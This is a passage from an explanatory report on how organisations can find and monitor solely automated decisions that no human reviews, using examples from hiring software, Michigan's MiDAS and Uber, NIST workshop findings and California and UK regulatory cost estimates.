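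The relationship can be written as a formula. Let e be the error rate among all decisions, r the reversal rate, and k how many times as likely a wrongly treated person is to appeal as a correctly treated one:

e / (1 − e) = r / (k × (1 − r))

With r = 0.6 and k = 3.5, the right-hand side is about 0.43, which gives an error rate of 30%. But nobody can work out k from the appeals alone, because it depends on the people who didn't appeal. The appeals show only that at least 240 decisions (2.4%) were wrong and at least 160 were right.

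To estimate the remaining errors, the agency has to examine cases that were not appealed. If it draws 300 of those 9,600 cases at random and finds 15 errors, it can estimate that 5% of them, or 480, were wrong. Adding the 240 successful appeals gives 720 wrong decisions, an overall error rate of 7.2%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate is probably between 5% and 10%. Reporting the 60% success rate of appeals as the error rate would greatly exaggerate it, and counting only successful appeals would miss about two-thirds of the errors.

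Michigan's 93% figure is much better evidence than an appeal reversal rate, because the agency reviewed automated findings whether or not the claimant had appealed. But the figure covers only fraud findings, not everything MiDAS did.

Pooled access requests can have the same selection problem. WIE International, a foundation suing Uber on behalf of drivers, alleges that Uber unlawfully sets pay and allocates trips through solely automated decisions. It collected trip data through access requests and had the economics consultancy Oxera analyse it. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, 48% of drivers in the Dutch data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% had lost income, by an average of £5,337.

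Pooling the requests was valuable because no driver could have found this pattern from their own trips. But the figures are preliminary estimates prepared for one side in a lawsuit, and drivers whose income fell may have been more likely to request their data. The percentages can't be applied to all Uber drivers without checking how the foundation recruited those in the sample. A fall in income also doesn't show whether a person reviewed the decisions.

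### When one successful appeal is enough

Selection matters much less if an appeal exposes a fault in a rule rather than a problem in one person's case, such as a missing payslip. When a tribunal rules that averaging can't prove a debt, the same objection applies to every debt based on averaging, including those of people who never appealed. The Australian government therefore didn't need a representative sample to see that the fault extended beyond the appealed cases.

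An organisation should therefore record whether each reversal came from a fact about one person or from a rule, data source or setting that also affected others. If others were affected, it can search its decision records for everyone with the same rule version and correct their decisions without waiting for them to appeal. If staff enter only "decision changed" for both kinds of reversal, the organisation will correct the decisions of the few people who appealed and keep applying the faulty rule to everyone else.

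## How is the monitoring kept current, and what does it cost?

An organisation can find every unreviewed decision it makes in January and still have new unreviewed decisions by March, even if it buys and builds nothing. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications a week. Its software automatically rejects the 300 that score below 50, and the inventory correctly lists those rejections as solely automated. Two recruiters review the other 700 at three minutes each. This takes 35 of the 40 hours a week they have between them.

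Then one recruiter leaves. The other has only 20 hours a week for reviews, so the coverage ratio falls from 1.14 to 0.57, and about 300 applicants a week can no longer get a proper review. The software, its settings and the inventory entry have not changed.

### Changes that remove a review

| Change | How it removes the review | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody raises a rejection threshold | People whom a recruiter used to assess now get an automatic rejection | Settings and their change history |
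| The supplier adds a feature | An update switches on automatic rejection, or lets any recruiter do so | Release notes, and the settings before and after the update |
| A service account gains permissions | Software that could only recommend can now make an outcome final | Permission logs |
| Reviewers leave, or applications increase | Staff have too little time for each case | Rosters and application counts |
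| Reviewers change their habits | They stop opening low-scoring applications | Share of rejections that nobody opened |

Software can send an alert as soon as a setting or permission changes. Staffing and habits often change gradually, so somebody has to check them regularly.

### The running process

An alert should go out for any change that could affect who gets an adverse outcome. It should give the old and new values, the login used to make the change and the number of people affected. If alerts also go out whenever somebody edits an email template, recipients will soon ignore them. For important thresholds, the employer can require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect.

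A monthly comparison can catch what the alerts miss. Somebody compares the inventory with the logins that recorded outcomes, and recalculates the coverage ratio and the share of unopened rejections. If a change takes 300 people a week out of review, 1,300 people could be affected before a monthly comparison catches it, and 15,600 before an annual survey does.

Each finding needs a named owner, a deadline and a test for closing it. California's privacy regulator quotes an industry expert on cybersecurity audits in its economic assessment of draft rules (CPPA, 2024). The expert says internal auditors assign serious findings to named people, who have 30, 60 or 90 days to fix them, usually in time for a quarterly audit committee.

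Redesigning a process may reasonably take thirty days, but this employer would reject another 1,300 people in that time. Somebody therefore needs the power to pause the workflow the same day, without asking the manager whose hiring targets depend on it. The pause should stop only adverse outcomes, because pausing everything at a benefits office, for example, would also stop payments.

### A threshold raised on a Friday

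By Friday afternoon, 140 applicants with scores from 50 to 59 are waiting for the remaining recruiter. Raising the threshold to 60 would leave 400 applications a week to review, which would take exactly the 20 hours available.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 16:52 | The recruiter raises the threshold from 50 to 60. The software marks the 140 waiting applicants as rejected and schedules their emails for 10:00 on Monday. |
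| Friday 16:53 | The head of recruitment, who owns this workflow, and a deputy receive an alert. |
| Friday 17:15 | The deputy pauses all rejection emails. New applications still arrive. |
| Monday 09:30 | The head of recruitment asks about the change and learns about the queue. |
| Monday 11:00 | The head of recruitment restores the threshold of 50, returns 230 applicants to the queue (the original 140 and 90 who applied over the weekend) and restarts the emails. |
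| Tuesday | A colleague starts reviewing applications for 20 hours a week until the employer fills the vacancy. |
| The following Monday | The head of recruitment checks that no service account has rejected anyone who scored 50 to 59 since the correction, and closes the finding. |

The pause worked only because the software held the emails until Monday. If it had sent them immediately, 140 people would have received rejections before anyone could read the alert. A delay of one working day does applicants little harm.

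The employer could have kept the new threshold. To judge how that would affect applicants, the head of recruitment looked at the last 400 people who scored 50 to 59 and found that recruiters had invited 24 of them to interview. At that rate, the change would have rejected 18 people a week whom a recruiter would have invited. In the UK, the employer would also have had to provide the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions to 300 more people a week.

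### NIST's workshops on monitoring

The example assumes that one employer controls the settings, the logs and the staff, which is often not the case. For Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, the agency reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops brought together 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. (The report gives the total as "over 250", but these figures add up to 216.)

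Several difficulties that participants described also affect a search for unreviewed decisions. One was "adapting to rapid releases from vendors", including checking that a new feature complies with policy before anyone uses it. Another was collecting logs from systems spread over many machines. Participants also found it hard to know which systems staff used on personal devices.

The participants did not agree on who should monitor a system or who should fix any problems found. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also discussed whether checks should follow a fixed schedule or be triggered by particular events. For unreviewed decisions, the employer needs both kinds of check, because a threshold can change in a second, while reviewers' habits may take months to change.

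Participants also wondered when an AI feature inside a commercial product becomes too minor to monitor. An employer can decide by looking at the outcome. Even a small feature needs monitoring if it rejects applicants, but a spelling corrector probably doesn't, however sophisticated it is.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The closest to checking human review is "human factors", which covers how people and systems interact. This category made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest researchers may have neglected it. The report concentrates on generative AI and collects problems rather than testing solutions, so an employer can't use it to determine which monitoring method works best.

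### How record-keeping changes the work it records

Monitoring also affects reviewers. *Accountability Capture*, the survey of 100 practitioners, builds on a 1993 theory by Agre, who argued that organisations must reorganise work before computers can track it. They divide the work into units that a computer can represent, make people follow those units, and then record and analyse the results. Suppose an employer defines a review as opening a file, reading it and choosing an outcome. A recruiter who used to phone applicants about gaps in their CVs may stop, because the calls don't count as part of the review.

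The researchers used multiple-choice questions and optional written answers. The main results on how record-keeping affected organisations were:

| Reported effect | Respondents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58, of whom 50 called the changes positive |
| The organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| Employees pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it | 23 |
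| Employees changed their behaviour | 22 |
| The organisation had to record information it would prefer not to | 16 |

Some employees became more careful about recording customers' details. Others became less active or "depressed and less focused", and one respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". In the most serious workaround, employees temporarily edited records before audits. But one respondent said that some colleagues avoided record-keeping because they struggled with the technology, so missing entries aren't necessarily dishonest.

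The paper also describes "coffee badging", in which employees who must come to the office swipe their card and soon leave. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. Reviewers could get around a minimum time in a similar way. If an employer treats any review under three minutes as suspicious, a reviewer can open a file, wait three minutes and click "reject". This lengthens the logged review time without helping the applicant.

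The survey shows that an organisation should expect some staff to adapt to whatever it measures. It can't show how many claims handlers or recruiters would wait before clicking, because most respondents had five years' experience or less and were describing record-keeping in general.

### Privacy, surveillance and legal exposure

Decision records can contain health details, debts and accusations of fraud, and collecting them in one place makes a leak worse. Most of the monitoring doesn't need this information. Alerts use settings and logins, and the capacity test uses only totals. The employer can keep the full records separately, limit who can open them, log each access and delete them when the period for complaints and legal duties ends.

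Deleting everything sensitive wouldn't solve the problem, though. *Accountability Capture* cites a British police force whose face recognition system deleted images of people it didn't recognise. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. Similarly, if an employer deletes the CVs of everyone it rejects, nobody can check whether the software misread them.

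Timing reviewers is workplace surveillance, even if it is meant to protect applicants. An employer can make this less intrusive by reporting times for teams, looking at individuals only for a specific reason, and telling staff in advance what it records. It should also keep the times out of performance reviews. A promise to do so may not be enough, since 47 of the 100 respondents reported using records for staff performance. Staff would have more reason to believe the promise if line managers had no access to the data.

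The employer shouldn't set a minimum time per case, because reviewers can meet it by waiting. Seeded cases are a better test, since a reviewer who doesn't read the file will still miss the error. The capacity test also limits how far reviewers can mislead the employer. A recruiter with 20 hours can't spend three minutes on each of 700 files unless several are open at once, which the log should show.

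The legal objection is harder to answer. Monitoring may create written proof that the organisation knew nobody was reviewing its decisions, and a claimant's lawyer may obtain it. Rao and colleagues cite research listing legal exposure among the reasons companies resist transparency. An organisation that reviews nothing and expects nobody to investigate may well be safer without records in the short term.

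But missing records also create legal risk, as Uber found in the Amsterdam case. Under California's SB 947, an employer may have to prove that it followed the rules when it dismissed somebody. Records are most useful to organisations that review decisions properly. Keeping them is riskiest for organisations that find a fault and leave it unfixed, which is another reason to give every finding a deadline.

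### A minimal version for a small employer

A small employer that uses only bought software doesn't need process mining or a monitoring team. A café chain with 600 applicants a year could do the following:

1. List the outcomes that matter, such as rejecting applicants, cutting shifts and dismissing staff, and write down who decides each one.
2. Switch off automatic rejection unless the chain really needs it, and give only one or two people the right to change settings.
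3. Save a copy of the settings each month and compare it with the previous one.
4. Pick ten recent rejections at random and find out who read each application, and whether they did so before the email went out.
5. Multiply the month's applications by the time a proper review takes, and compare the result with the hours available.
6. Name one person who can stop rejections, and keep a one-page list of problems, deadlines and fixes.

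Ten cases are enough to find a widespread problem but not a rare one. If nobody reviewed half the rejections, the chance that all ten cases would look fine is about 0.1%. If nobody reviewed 10% of them, the chance is about 35%. Someone other than the reviewer should check the ten cases, so a chain with only one manager could ask its bookkeeper to do it.

The supplier has most of the evidence, so the chain should ask for access to it in the contract. The supplier should agree to:

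- keep new decision features switched off until the customer enables them, and give notice of changes that affect scores;
- let the customer export the settings and their change history;
- record each applicant's score, the threshold and model version, who or what made the outcome final, and when anyone opened the application;
- use separate logins for people and software;
- let the customer delay or pause rejection emails;
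- keep the records for an agreed period, and hand them over in a readable format when the contract ends;
- help answer applicants' requests by an agreed deadline, without charging extra.

California's draft rules, as CPPA described them in 2024, required service providers to help businesses answer requests about automated decisions. An employer elsewhere can try to get the same help by contract, but a small customer often has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Before buying, the manager can still use a free trial to submit an invented application, reject it and ask for the complete record. If the supplier can't provide it, the chain can choose another product or keep a spreadsheet of who read each application and when.

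### What official cost estimates cover

No official impact assessment cited here includes a separate cost for this kind of monitoring. In its draft assessment, the ICO estimates only one cost to organisations, £111 for reading its guidance. It assumes that one manager, at £35 an hour including non-wage costs, reads the 14,184 words once in three hours and ten minutes. The ICO acknowledges that large organisations will probably spend more. It also lists the costs of record-keeping, supplier checks, fairness testing and answering requests, but doesn't estimate them. It attributes these costs mainly to the legislation rather than to its guidance.

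California's privacy agency, the CPPA, published larger figures in 2024, when it estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions would cost each affected business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. It assumed 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, mostly for notices, opt-outs and access requests, and expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much. The agency had no data on how many businesses used such systems, so it calculated total costs assuming that 25%, 50% or 100% of the businesses covered by the state's privacy law did.

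Business groups considered the 2024 estimates too low. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that they left out staff costs such as overtime, which would add more than $1 billion to the total for the whole package of rules. The regulator later narrowed the package. According to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it limited the automated decision rules to significant decisions and deleted a duty to evaluate some biometric technology. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that narrowing the package cut its estimated ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

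CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* for the final package estimates that a small business would pay $6,058 to $38,225 initially and then $16,377 a year. These amounts also include cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so they are not the cost of just checking who reviewed job applications.

The minimal version would take the café chain about 20 hours in the first year, or £700 at the ICO's hourly rate, assuming eight hours of setup and an hour of checks a month. Reviewing 600 applications at three minutes each would take another 30 hours, or £1,050, but a chain that already reviews them properly has that cost anyway. These estimates are based on assumptions rather than measurements, and they leave out legal advice and any extra fee from the supplier.

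They also leave out the harm the checks might prevent. The ICO points out that when automated decisions go wrong, the harm often falls on the people affected rather than on the organisation. An employer that counts only its own costs will therefore tend to spend too little on monitoring.
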